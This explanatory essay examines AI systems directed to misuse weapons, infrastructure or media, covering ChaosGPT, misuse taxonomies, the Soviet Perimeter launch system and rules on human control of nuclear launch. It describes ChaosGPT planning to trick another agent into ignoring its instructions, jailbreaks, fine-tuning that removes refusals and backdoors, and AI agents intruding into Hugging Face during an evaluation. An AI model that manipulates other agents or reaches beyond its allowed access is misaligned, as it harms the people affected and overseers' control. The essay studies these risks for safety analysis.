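# AI systems directed to misuse weapons, infrastructure or mass media: when they would be dangerous

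## Capability, direction and access: what makes such a system dangerous

An artificial intelligence (AI) system with no design fault and no goals of its own can still do great harm if someone directs it to and it can reach something that matters, such as a weapon, a power grid or a large audience. An army, a criminal group, a company or a single user may direct it. Writers on AI safety mostly call this danger misuse, and discuss it alongside accidents and the possibility that an AI system will pursue goals nobody gave it. The danger from a directed system depends on several factors that vary separately, and a system can have one of them in full and still be harmless.

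ChaosGPT was harmless in this way. In early April 2023 a user of Auto-GPT, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out a long task by itself, told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. Auto-GPT has the model plan how to reach a goal and split the plan into small tasks. It can search the web, save notes to files that act as a memory, and start other AI agents to help. ChaosGPT was a modified copy that ran through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Know Your Meme, and its user had set it to "continuous mode", in which the program keeps going until it reaches the goal. The program displayed a warning that continuing was at the user's own risk. The user typed "y" to continue, according to Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT*.

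ChaosGPT then searched for the most destructive weapons, found a news article on the Tsar Bomba (the Soviet nuclear device of 1961), and planned a tweet about it to attract followers interested in such weapons. It started a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, to research deadly weapons, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to trick it into ignoring its instructions, but the plan failed, and ChaosGPT continued searching on its own. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, its effect on the world was limited to two tweets, posted to an account with 19 followers.

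In *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, the Center for AI Safety attributed this to a lack of "both the intelligence and the means". Intelligence and means are different things, and it helps to have a fixed term for each.

Capability is what a system can do if someone directs it to and it has the necessary access. Direction is the goal or instruction people give it. Access consists of the connections, permissions, materials or audience through which the system's output takes effect. Granted access is given on purpose by an owner, while taken access is obtained without the owner's permission, for example by breaking into a network or running fake accounts. The director is whoever directs the system, whether its designer, owner, operator or user, or a thief. A safeguard is any technical, physical, organisational or legal barrier that stops directed harm by blocking capability, direction or access.

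ChaosGPT had clear direction but little access or capability. It could use only a search engine and a Twitter account that almost nobody read, and agents of its generation struggled with long plans and repeated their own mistakes. Safeguards played little part in its failure, since the warning did not prevent its use and the second agent's refusal only deprived it of one research assistant.

Access should be considered separately from capability and direction because tests of a model do not measure it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities and, separately, for a model's propensity to use them for harm. A model could get the same results on both kinds of test whether its buyer puts it in a chat window or in the control room of a dam.

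Directed harm differs from harm caused by mistakes or misalignment. In a mistake, nobody wants the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. In what the paper calls misalignment, the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend, and nobody gave it the harmful aim. The July 2026 intrusion into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents during a cyber evaluation is closer to misalignment. As a rough test, harm was directed if the director would recognise the result as what they asked for. Real events can mix these kinds, and the Future of Life Institute warns that a military could lose control of a system it had designed to do harm.

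### "Programmed to do something devastating"

An AI system directed to do harm has been a standard scenario of AI risk for years. *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer for general readers from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risk, lists it first of the two scenarios that experts are said to think most likely: "The AI is programmed to do something devastating". The example is autonomous weapons, which could cause mass casualties in the wrong hands. An arms race in them could also lead to an unplanned war, and their makers would have reason to make them hard to switch off so that an enemy could not disable them. In the second scenario, people give the system a good goal and it uses destructive means to achieve it. For example, an obedient car asked to reach the airport as fast as possible gets its passenger there sick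 and pursued by helicopters.

NCC-MITA's *How can AI be dangerous?*, on a Maltese government site, repeats both of the institute's scenarios almost word for word, with ten police cars in place of the helicopters. It omits the institute's statement that the danger in the first scenario exists "even with narrow AI" (systems built for a single task) and grows as intelligence and autonomy increase. The omission is important because a directed system with little intelligence can still be dangerous if it has enough access.

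The institute then drops the first scenario. It concludes from its examples that the worry about advanced AI "isn't malevolence but competence", and the rest of the explainer deals with systems whose goals differ from human ones. That conclusion fits the car example but not the weapon example, where a person is malevolent. By 2024 the institute was grouping the risks differently. *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024) lists bad actors, systemic risks and rogue AI, and puts AI in nuclear command and control under systemic risks, as something that could go wrong without a bad actor.

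"Programmed" is also an odd word for a modern AI system. In conventional software, a programmer specifies what the machine does in each case, and anyone who can edit the code can change its purpose. Nobody writes a large language model's behaviour this way. A developer chooses an objective, which is a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs score well. People can direct the system at this stage and at several later ones, and different people control each stage.

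The developer sets the training objective, but anyone who gains access to the developer's machines could change it. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a hacker who flips one sign in a medical system's scoring function, so that the system tries to maximise cases of cancer. Researchers have since done something similar with a drug-discovery model. Language models are scored less directly, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes the usual methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to score well with that second model. Constitutional AI works in much the same way, except that a language model supplies the comparisons. Companies use both methods to make models helpful,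 honest and harmless, but the methods can instil other preferences just as well. The inventors of constitutional AI acknowledged that it makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

Fine-tuning is further training, usually on far less data. The people who could direct a system at this stage include its developer, customers who buy fine-tuning from the developer as a service, and, for an open-weight model, nearly everybody. An open-weight model is one whose parameters people can download, so its developer no longer controls its use. Very small amounts of fine-tuning can cheaply overwrite the restraint that earlier training put in, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call that restraint something like "a shallow behavioral gloss". Someone fine-tuning a model could also plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Someone who holds the parameters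 may not need to train the model at all. They can use representation engineering, which inserts patterns into the model's internal activations while it runs, to make it more or less honest, or more or less prone to seek power.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator (whoever runs the service) gives the model. Users normally do not see it. The operator can rewrite it in minutes, and it does not change the model's parameters.

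The last source of direction is the user's request, which is where ChaosGPT got its goals. Users are the largest group directing a model and have the least power over it. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but users look for wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get around this training. Many jailbreaks exploit conflicts between the model's training to be helpful and its training to be harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung found that, as of 2025, no company had managed to prevent jailbreaks despite the effort spent. A user can also leave out the harmful purpose and give the system false information instead, a method Yampolskiy also mentions.

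### Is AI made malevolent on purpose the worst kind?

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, classified the ways an AI system could become dangerous by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause: on purpose, by mistake, from the environment, or independently, meaning that the system changes itself. The deliberate causes before deployment include building military robots, drones and cyber weapons, writing software that commits crimes while shielding its author from the law, and sabotage by anyone with access to the project, even a janitor. After deployment, they include bad orders, hacking, and what he calls a "just add goals" architecture, an off-the-shelf AI product that is fully capable but needs its buyer to supply the goals, roughly as Auto-GPT did eight years later.

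*TASRA* (2023), a later taxonomy of societal-scale risks, objects that Yampolskiy's classification presumes a single intention among a system's creators, when there may be none if several AI systems built for different ends are involved. Its own scheme starts from accountability and separates weaponization by criminals from weaponization by states. Yampolskiy also adopted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of AI hazard, in which the threat comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication rather than from the actuators it can reach. It seems wrong that this definition would exclude a crude program with authority to fire missiles. The term "malevolent" also depends on whose values are applied. Yampolskiy himself points out that an AI correctly built by the Islamic State to enforce its law would look malevolent in the West, and that a Western one built to enforce liberal democracy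 would look malevolent to the Islamic State. "Direction" avoids this problem, since one can establish what somebody told a system to do without first settling whose values are right.

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) focuses on AI made malevolent on purpose. Pistono and Yampolskiy list who might want such a system: militaries, governments, corporations seeking a monopoly, hackers, criminals, doomsday cults, depressed people who want to die by AI, and even AI safety researchers short of funding. They then invert the field's safety advice to identify four practices likely to produce a dangerous system even when the people involved mean no harm. These are releasing the system untested onto public networks; giving it unlimited information, including people's personal data; giving it goals nobody has checked for side effects; and putting it in charge of critical infrastructure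 such as energy plants, financial markets or nuclear weapons. Only the unchecked goals concern direction, while the other three mostly concern access that people grant the system.

The paper is weaker on how an AI would gain access that nobody grants it. It argues that because officers and even civilians have breached security at nuclear facilities, a sufficiently advanced AI could do it "with ease". But setting off the weapons at a storage site is much harder than getting in, and the argument takes that harder step for granted. By the sections on government and the military, the AI is also choosing its own strategy, and it is no longer clear that anyone is directing it.

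Yampolskiy claims that an AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous type and the most difficult to defend against. Someone who designs for harm can include any flaw that other people produce by accident, so a deliberately malevolent AI can have the worst flaws of every other type. This is hard to fault as a claim about the worst design someone could choose, but it leaves open how often anyone would choose that design and whether the system would do what its maker wanted.

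The best objection concerns the second gap. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write about AGI, by which they mean future systems better than humans at virtually all cognitive work. To misuse such a system, a person has to be able to steer it. If its goals differ from the operator's, the operator cannot use it to set up a dictatorship or carry out any other plan with many steps. The dangers of separate flaws therefore do not simply add up. A would-be dictator who built in a drive for independence, one of the mistakes on Yampolskiy's list, would wreck their own plan. They need a system that is well aligned in the narrow technical sense, meaning that it tries to do what its designers or users want, and preferably one that keeps doing so as those wishes change.

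This seems right about directors who want something in particular. It applies less to the doomsday cult, which may not care who is in control at the end. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also allow that partial control might be enough for a single act, and with a very powerful system a single act could be catastrophic.

The other half of Yampolskiy's claim, about defence, holds up better. A hostile person, unlike an overloaded power line, looks for gaps in the protection. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside for a similar reason. Without an adversary, they argue, ordinary testing and engineering can cut the risk drastically, and they expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment. Whether deliberate misuse is worse than misalignment is still an open question, and reducing one may increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that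 many current alignment techniques, and their foreseeable improvements, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they make a system easier to steer for everyone who gets hold of it. In principle a developer could avoid this by aligning the system with the interests of all who count morally, but in practice anyone who has the parameters can redirect it with a little fine-tuning.

### The conditions as a chain

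For one possible director and one kind of harm over a fixed period, say a year, the conditions multiply:

P(harm) = P(D) × P(A | D) × P(C | D, A) × P(F | D, A, C)

The bar means "given that". D is direction, meaning that the person tells a system to do the harm. A is access, given direction. C is capability, given direction and access. F is the failure of every safeguard in the way, given the other three.

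Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance a system is directed to misuse weapons, infrastructure or mass media is 0.01. If that happens, the chance that it has or gets the access it needs is 0.1, the chance that it is then capable enough is 0.5, and the chance that the safeguards then fail is 0.2. The chance that all four happen is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand.

Suppose the director already controls both the access and the safeguards, as is roughly true of a government with its own missiles or the owner of a media platform. The second and fourth factors become 1, and the result is 0.01 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.005, or one in two hundred. This is fifty times the earlier result, although the model and the chance of a bad order are the same. A full 1 is the extreme case, since officers may refuse and courts may step in, but much of the protection is gone.

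Most of the safeguards that AI developers describe do little against a developer or owner who wants to cause harm, because they are designed to stop other people. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user's instructing the system to cause harm "against the intent of the developer", which leaves out a developer who wants the harm. Their safeguards accordingly include training the model to decline harmful requests, monitoring its use, limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted customers and guarding the parameters against theft. Hardening likely targets, for instance by patching weak points in infrastructure before anyone attacks them, is the one safeguard on their list that would still work against an owner. *TASRA* describes a similar technical limit. A developer can wrap a model in a filter that rejects forbidden inputs, but a person who holds the software can remove the filter. Cryptographic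 scrambling might prevent that one day, but in 2023 it was still far too slow to be practical. It might also hold back states that lack strong AI laboratories of their own, but a state that has them can build its own version without a filter.

The formula uses conditional probabilities because the conditions tend to occur together: someone who seriously means to attack a power grid is much likelier than a stranger to have a way into one. Multiplying four separate base rates would give a far smaller, misleading number. Better capability also raises other factors. The Future of Life Institute argues in an explainer that a superintelligent system would need no robot body to cause trouble, "merely an internet connection", since it could pay or manipulate people to do the rest. On this view, capability lets a system take access it was not given. Suppose a better model doubles the first example's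 chances of access, of capability and of safeguards failing. The result is 0.01 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.0008, eight times the original, even though no one has become more malicious.

The danger also depends on how many people might direct the system to cause harm. The Center for AI Safety drew this lesson from ChaosGPT: once an AI capable of severe harm exists, "it only takes one person to ask". If ten thousand people each had an independent 0.0001 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be about 63 per cent. But their chances are probably not independent, because the users of one chatbot all face the same safeguards. A jailbreak posted online can push the last factor towards 1 for all of them in an afternoon, and a patch can lower it again just as fast. A patch can't reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

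## Perimeter: a nuclear launch system with instructions given in advance

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, better known in the West as the Dead Hand, to get a nuclear counterattack launched after an enemy had killed the people entitled to order one. The state itself gave the system both its instructions and its access to weapons. Perimeter went on duty in January 1985, and Russia appears to have kept it in service since.

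The Soviet Union needed Perimeter because it planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever missiles had survived, which would be impossible if nobody was left to order the launch. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) recounts that a high-level Soviet commission recommended this strategy, a "deep second strike", in the second half of the 1960s. One Soviet document suggests that the planners expected only about 15 per cent of their mobile launchers to survive, and thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. They rejected the alternative of launching on warning, while the enemy's missiles were still in the air, partly because Soviet radars detected missiles too late to leave time for a decision.

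Soviet leaders took the threat of a surprise attack seriously. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said the agency's "main objective" from 1981 was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike. American planners worried about a similar attack on their own government, and successive presidents gave generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Bruce Blair (2014), an American specialist in nuclear command, writes that such delegation was unacceptable in the Soviet Union's centralised political culture. The Soviets instead dug deep command bunkers and turned to automation.

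The Ministry of Defence ordered work on Perimeter in 1974. Its forerunner, Signal, dated from 1967 and could send 30 prepared orders from headquarters to the missile units. Colonel Valery Yarynich later had the job of perfecting Perimeter, which West Hawaii Today (2012) calls a troubled, partly automatic system. Engineers flew Perimeter's command rocket seven times between 1979 and 1986, with six full successes and one partial success.

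*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) described a rehearsal of the whole chain on 13 November 1984. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent a message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the unlock codes that normally keep lower ranks from launching, and it allowed the station to operate without further orders. The station then sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order, and an SS-18 launched from its silo toward a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence had tracked the two launches, which were 40 minutes apart and looked like an unremarkable test.

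### The launch sequence

The reported sequence has five steps. Accounts from different people disagree in places, most of all about the fourth step.

1. **Activation (human).** In peacetime, Soviet missile forces could not physically carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the communication channels and authorised a reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions. Podvig describes a conference call that probably had to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, who would send the command from portable terminals. Since it was not yet an order to launch, the threshold for sending it was not especially high.
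2. **Evidence of nuclear explosions (automatic).** Sensors looked for the light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure that a nuclear explosion produces.
3. **Loss of contact (automatic, as Yarynich described it).** If the sensors had registered an explosion, the system checked its links to the General Staff. If the links still worked, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, it shut down, because someone alive could presumably still give the order. If the links were dead, it went on to the next step.
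4. **The decision to launch (human in most later accounts).** Authority passed to a duty crew in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. **Transmission (automatic).** Command rockets took off and, during a flight of about 30 minutes, broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles below. According to Blair, those missiles would then fire without any action by their local crews, even the ones on trucks.

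Perimeter needed very little intelligence. Yarynich described a short series of if/then conditions, and a burglar alarm works on much the same principle, although Engadget's *Hitting the Books* headline calls Perimeter an AI. The system was dangerous because its owner had connected it to thousands of warheads, supplied the codes and decided in advance what it would do. After the leadership agreed, the General Staff only had to send a message, whereas an outsider who wanted the same result would have had to defeat the codes, the bunkers and the crews.

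The Soviet state owned both Perimeter and its safeguards. Podvig reports that the designers of the Soviet command system wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That standard does little against a leadership that activates the system by mistake or intends to start a war. Most of the safeguards that AI developers describe also do little against a system's owner.

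### Did the crew have a choice?

In 1993 Blair wrote that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. On that description, the crew's role was more to operate the system than to decide whether to launch. Colonel General Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, had gone further in 1992, describing a system that would launch all the missiles automatically once someone had activated it in a crisis.

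In Yarynich's account, people decide whether to launch. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Dead Hand, also described people making the decision, in his case three duty officers in a spherical bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 magazine article, instead described a single man with a launch button. By 2007, Blair himself was calling the system "semi-automatic".

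Soviet designers considered a version without a crew, which Hoffman says they drew up and thought crazy. Colonel General Andrian Danilevich, a senior adviser on doctrine to the General Staff in the 1980s, said in 1992 that his side had judged automatic triggers too dangerous, and also unnecessary once early warning and missile readiness had improved. Viktor Surikov, who had been deputy director of a missile research institute, said that Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev turned the design down on General Korobushin's advice. That account is hard to reconcile with Korobushin's own statement that the automatic system existed.

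The best evidence that the Soviet Union rejected an automatic mode is in Soviet documents that Podvig cites. They record a 1980s proposal to switch on such a mode during a "threatening period" and to tell the adversary about it. They also show that the proposal had too little support in the leadership and that the command system never operated this way. Podvig concludes that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, but he says that no outsider knows how much freedom the crew of the reserve post had.

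Most of the rest is testimony, and the witnesses are not all independent. Yarynich knew the system from the inside, but he had helped to build it and was proud of it. Podvig cites a book by Yarynich for much of the launch procedure, and the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who wrote the 2009 article, interviewed him at length. Blair had spoken to Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details, but readers cannot check those interviews. Historians have better sources on the American side. Podvig had a collection of declassified documents for *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), though even there the accounts differ on some points.

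There is therefore fairly good evidence that Perimeter was not fully automatic, but little evidence that its crew had a real choice. Three officers who had lost contact with Moscow would have had nobody to ask, and perhaps no information beyond the readings that had already satisfied the system's conditions. Their training might also have taught them to treat those readings as an order.

Even less is public about the system today. Thompson said in 2009 that it was still in place but on lower alert, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. Sergey Karakayev, the commander of Russia's rocket forces, confirmed in 2011 that it was operational. Viktor Yesin, who held a top post in those forces in the 1990s, has said that it works and has been improved, but he warned in 2018 that it might become ineffective after the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range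 missiles. In the summer of 2025, former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who then announced that he had moved two nuclear submarines. None of these statements shows whether a crew still makes the launch decision, and officials who want to deter an enemy have reason to make the system sound formidable.

### Waiting instead of launching on a warning

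The argument for Perimeter is that it made waiting safer for a leader who sees a warning of incoming missiles. He has minutes to decide whether to launch. If he waits, he may be killed before he can order retaliation, but launching on a false warning would start a nuclear war. He could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation no longer depended on his survival. Yarynich told Thompson in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military".

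Some invented numbers show how this is supposed to work. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the warning is real, and that without Perimeter he would have only a 0.1 chance of getting a launch order out after a real attack. If he waits, the chance that the country is attacked and cannot retaliate is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If Perimeter raises the chance of getting the order out to 0.9, that figure falls to 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Perimeter therefore removes most of the reason to launch immediately, which would carry a 0.8 chance of starting a war by mistake with or without the system.

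The Soviets kept Perimeter secret, even though a deterrent can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. Thompson, in an extract reproduced in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), attributes this partly to Soviet secretiveness and fear that the United States would find a way to disable the system. But he also argues that the Soviets built it "to deter themselves", and for that purpose only their leaders had to know about it.

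This account of what Perimeter could do is convincing, but how much difference the system made is less certain. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders were already under little pressure to fire early, because their strategy assumed large losses and their procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before retaliating. He thinks they might even have dismissed a single explosion as an accident. Perimeter would have supported a habit of waiting that the rest of the system already encouraged.

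False inputs are the main danger. The usual example is from September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported several missiles launched from the United States and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. An alarm like that would not have been enough to make Perimeter launch, because the system also required evidence of explosions and a break in communications, but it might have led frightened leaders to activate the system.

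Once active, Perimeter had fewer independent checks than the list of steps suggests. One warhead exploding in Moscow, whether by accident or from a stray missile, could meet two of the conditions at once by setting off the sensors and cutting the links to the General Staff. The leaders who might have recognised an accident would be dead. Communications can also fail through neglect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* recounts that in January 1997 the defence minister, Igor Rodionov, wrote to President Boris Yeltsin that the command systems for Russia's nuclear forces were falling apart. Two years earlier, Yeltsin and his commanders had followed a rocket on their terminals for some eight minutes before they realised it was not an attack, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a response. Perimeter's crew could not have counted on having leaders who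 were alive and able to talk to each other, as Yeltsin and his commanders were.

Secrecy also created a risk, even if the system's main purpose was to calm Soviet leaders. An American president who did not know about Perimeter could have believed that killing the leadership in Moscow would prevent retaliation. When Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey said he hoped the Soviets had been "more sensible than that". The rejected automatic mode would have included a warning to the other side.

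Finally, nobody could have recalled the ballistic missiles after launch. If the crew had been wrong to launch them, they would still have reached their targets within the hour. Perimeter was also designed for a situation in which no government remained to stop the firing or negotiate an end to the war.

### A proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States might need its own automated system, based on AI. They worried about what they call attack-time compression. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched missile about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take six, and stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with hardly any warning. A president might then not have time to assess an attack, choose a response and transmit the order.

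They considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles carried by road or rail. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent. Or it could station missiles close to its adversaries, so that they too had only minutes to react and might prefer to negotiate. The fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the launch.

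Lowther and McGiffin say that their system would be much more than a dead man's switch, since it would decide the response from its own assessment of the incoming threat. The difference is even larger than they suggest, because Perimeter was meant to act after nuclear weapons had exploded and the leadership had gone silent, whereas their system would have to act while missiles were still on their way. It would therefore launch automatically on a warning, although the best justification for Perimeter's automation was that it gave leaders a reason not to launch on a warning.

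The article is more tentative than its title. It admits that AI fails often and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a program can learn the board game Go. It says that AI might ease the shortage of time only "to a small degree", and that its authors care more about the problem than about which remedy the country picks. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, a report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described the idea more bluntly as handing AI the launch button.

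A month later, the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien replied in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that the problem was largely imaginary. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives the president more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but cannot reach a command post in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but O'Brien points out that they have been one for decades. He thinks the new Russian weapons are meant to get past American missile defences. His argument makes the case for faster decisions much less urgent but doesn't refute it, because the vulnerability to submarine attack remains.

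His objection about data is harder to answer. An adversary would feed false information to American sensors before a war and attack the sensors and networks once it began. Unlike a Go program, which always has the correct positions of the stones, a launch system could be working from false data. If its designers made it ignore doubtful signals, it would delay in the same situations in which a president would, and there would be little point in having it. O'Brien accepts automation for sorting intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but its analysts did not connect them until January 1963. A program that had connected them sooner would have given the president relevant information and left the decision to him.

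Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on a sturdier second-strike force means accepting the deaths of many Americans. But an automated launch would not stop the incoming missiles either. Like a second-strike force, it could save those lives only by deterring the attack. O'Brien prefers cheaper ways to keep a decision-maker alive and in contact, such as mobile command posts, duplicate communications and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. He also suggests a letter of last resort, which a submarine carries with instructions in case its government is destroyed. Like Perimeter, the letter gives direction in advance, but a commander has to read it and carry it out.

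## Rules against letting AI decide a nuclear launch

No nuclear-armed state has announced that it lets an AI system decide whether to launch, and several have promised not to. The US launch procedure also requires people to act at every stage between the president's decision and the firing of a missile. Officials, legislators and diplomats have written rules to keep humans in control of launches. Most of these rules have little legal force, and most cover the decision to launch but not the information a president would use to make it.

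### From the president's order to the missile

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. He does not need the agreement of Congress, the defence secretary or any general, though he would normally speak to advisers first. In a surprise attack, that conversation would start from the warnings of infrared satellites that detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars that pick up the missile later in its flight. A military aide stays close to the president, carrying the war plans in a briefcase called the "football".

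To order a nuclear strike, the president chooses a plan and proves who he is. An officer in a military command centre reads out a challenge code, and the president gives the matching reply from a card he carries, called the "biscuit". This exchange does not test whether the order is sensible. An officer may refuse a plainly illegal order, but nobody in the chain of command has the authority to overrule the president because they think an order is unwise.

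The command centre then sends the launch crews a short encrypted message with the war plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. In an underground launch centre for land-based missiles, two officers compare the message with codes from their own safe, enter the unlock code and turn their keys at the same moment, because one person cannot reach all the switches. Normally a second crew in another launch centre has to do the same before a missile will fly, so two rogue officers can't launch one on their own. On a submarine, several officers check the message, which contains the combination to a safe holding a key they need for firing. Bombs for aircraft contain coded locks called permissive action links.

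Much of what the public knows about this procedure comes from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who also described Perimeter. He estimated that land-based missiles could launch about five minutes after the president's order, and submarine missiles after about fifteen. He also claimed that for years the Air Force had set the unlock code of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the lock could not delay a launch. The Air Force denied it. If Blair was right, the Air Force had quietly disabled a safeguard on its own weapons because it cared more about speed.

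The two-person crews and the locks protect well against a rogue officer or a thief, but much less well against a mistaken president, because the crews never see the warning data and train to carry out valid orders quickly.

### What software would need before it could launch

Under this procedure, software that decided to launch could not carry out its decision. The government would first have to give it the codes that authenticate the president, or drop the requirement for them, and let it write and send the launch message. People would still receive that message unless the military also built a link through which it fired the missiles directly, and stored the unlock codes where the software could use them. According to Blair, Perimeter's command rockets worked like this. The United States also had command rockets until 1991, but they only broadcast orders to crews, who still had to turn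 the keys.

Giving an AI system this access would take years of contracts, new hardware and testing, and many people would be in a position to object. An outsider who tried to take the access without permission would have to forge both the launch message and its codes, then get past crews who look for forgeries.

An AI system could cause a launch more easily by influencing what the president believes, without bypassing any locks or having access to weapons. If the president believes a warning system's report that an attack is under way, his reply to the challenge code will be correct, his order will be valid, and the crews will have every reason to obey it.

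### Promises, policies and a draft law

The broadest American commitment is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Defense Department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the people who assess a warning. But the review is only policy, and a later administration can replace it without asking Congress. Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment that year in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

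When US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed, according to the White House, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement, not a treaty. The two leaders did not define human control, and neither country can inspect the other's command system to check compliance.

A month later, in the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These include the validation of messages from command authorities and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions, and they correspond closely to the codes, crews and keys of the launch procedure. Although the provision is part of a statute, it only states policy, so it bans no particular system and carries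 no penalty.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until states have eliminated the weapons. Such resolutions do not bind states. Six of the nine states that voted against it, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States, have nuclear weapons. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

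Britain, France and the United States voted against something they had promised three years earlier, probably because they objected to the resolution's scope and to who was making the demand. Their own promise covers actions critical to a decision and lets them judge which actions those are. The resolution covers whole command systems, treats nuclear weapons as something to eliminate, and comes from a body in which most members have none. The United States and Russia also opposed resolutions that day on military AI in general and on lethal autonomous weapons, so they seem to resist UN texts on military AI of almost any kind. Britain and France opposed neither, which suggests that they objected to the nuclear subject. Russia may have a further reason to oppose the nuclear resolution, since it appears to keep Perimeter in service.

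The most advanced attempt at an actual ban is in the US Senate. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027, which would ban the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces the idea to a bipartisan attempt in 2023 by Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House. Democrats wrote the new text, and the Republican majority accepted it into the committee's draft. The draft also has rules on other autonomous weapons.

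The clause would be legally stronger than any earlier rule, because a president could not withdraw it alone, as he could a posture review. But it is narrower than the 2022 promise, because it covers only the decision to launch and not the information behind that decision. The clause would allow an AI system to detect an attack, estimate its size, rank the responses and recommend one, as long as a person then decided. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill on 2 June that would also ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons, but the committee did not adopt that ban.

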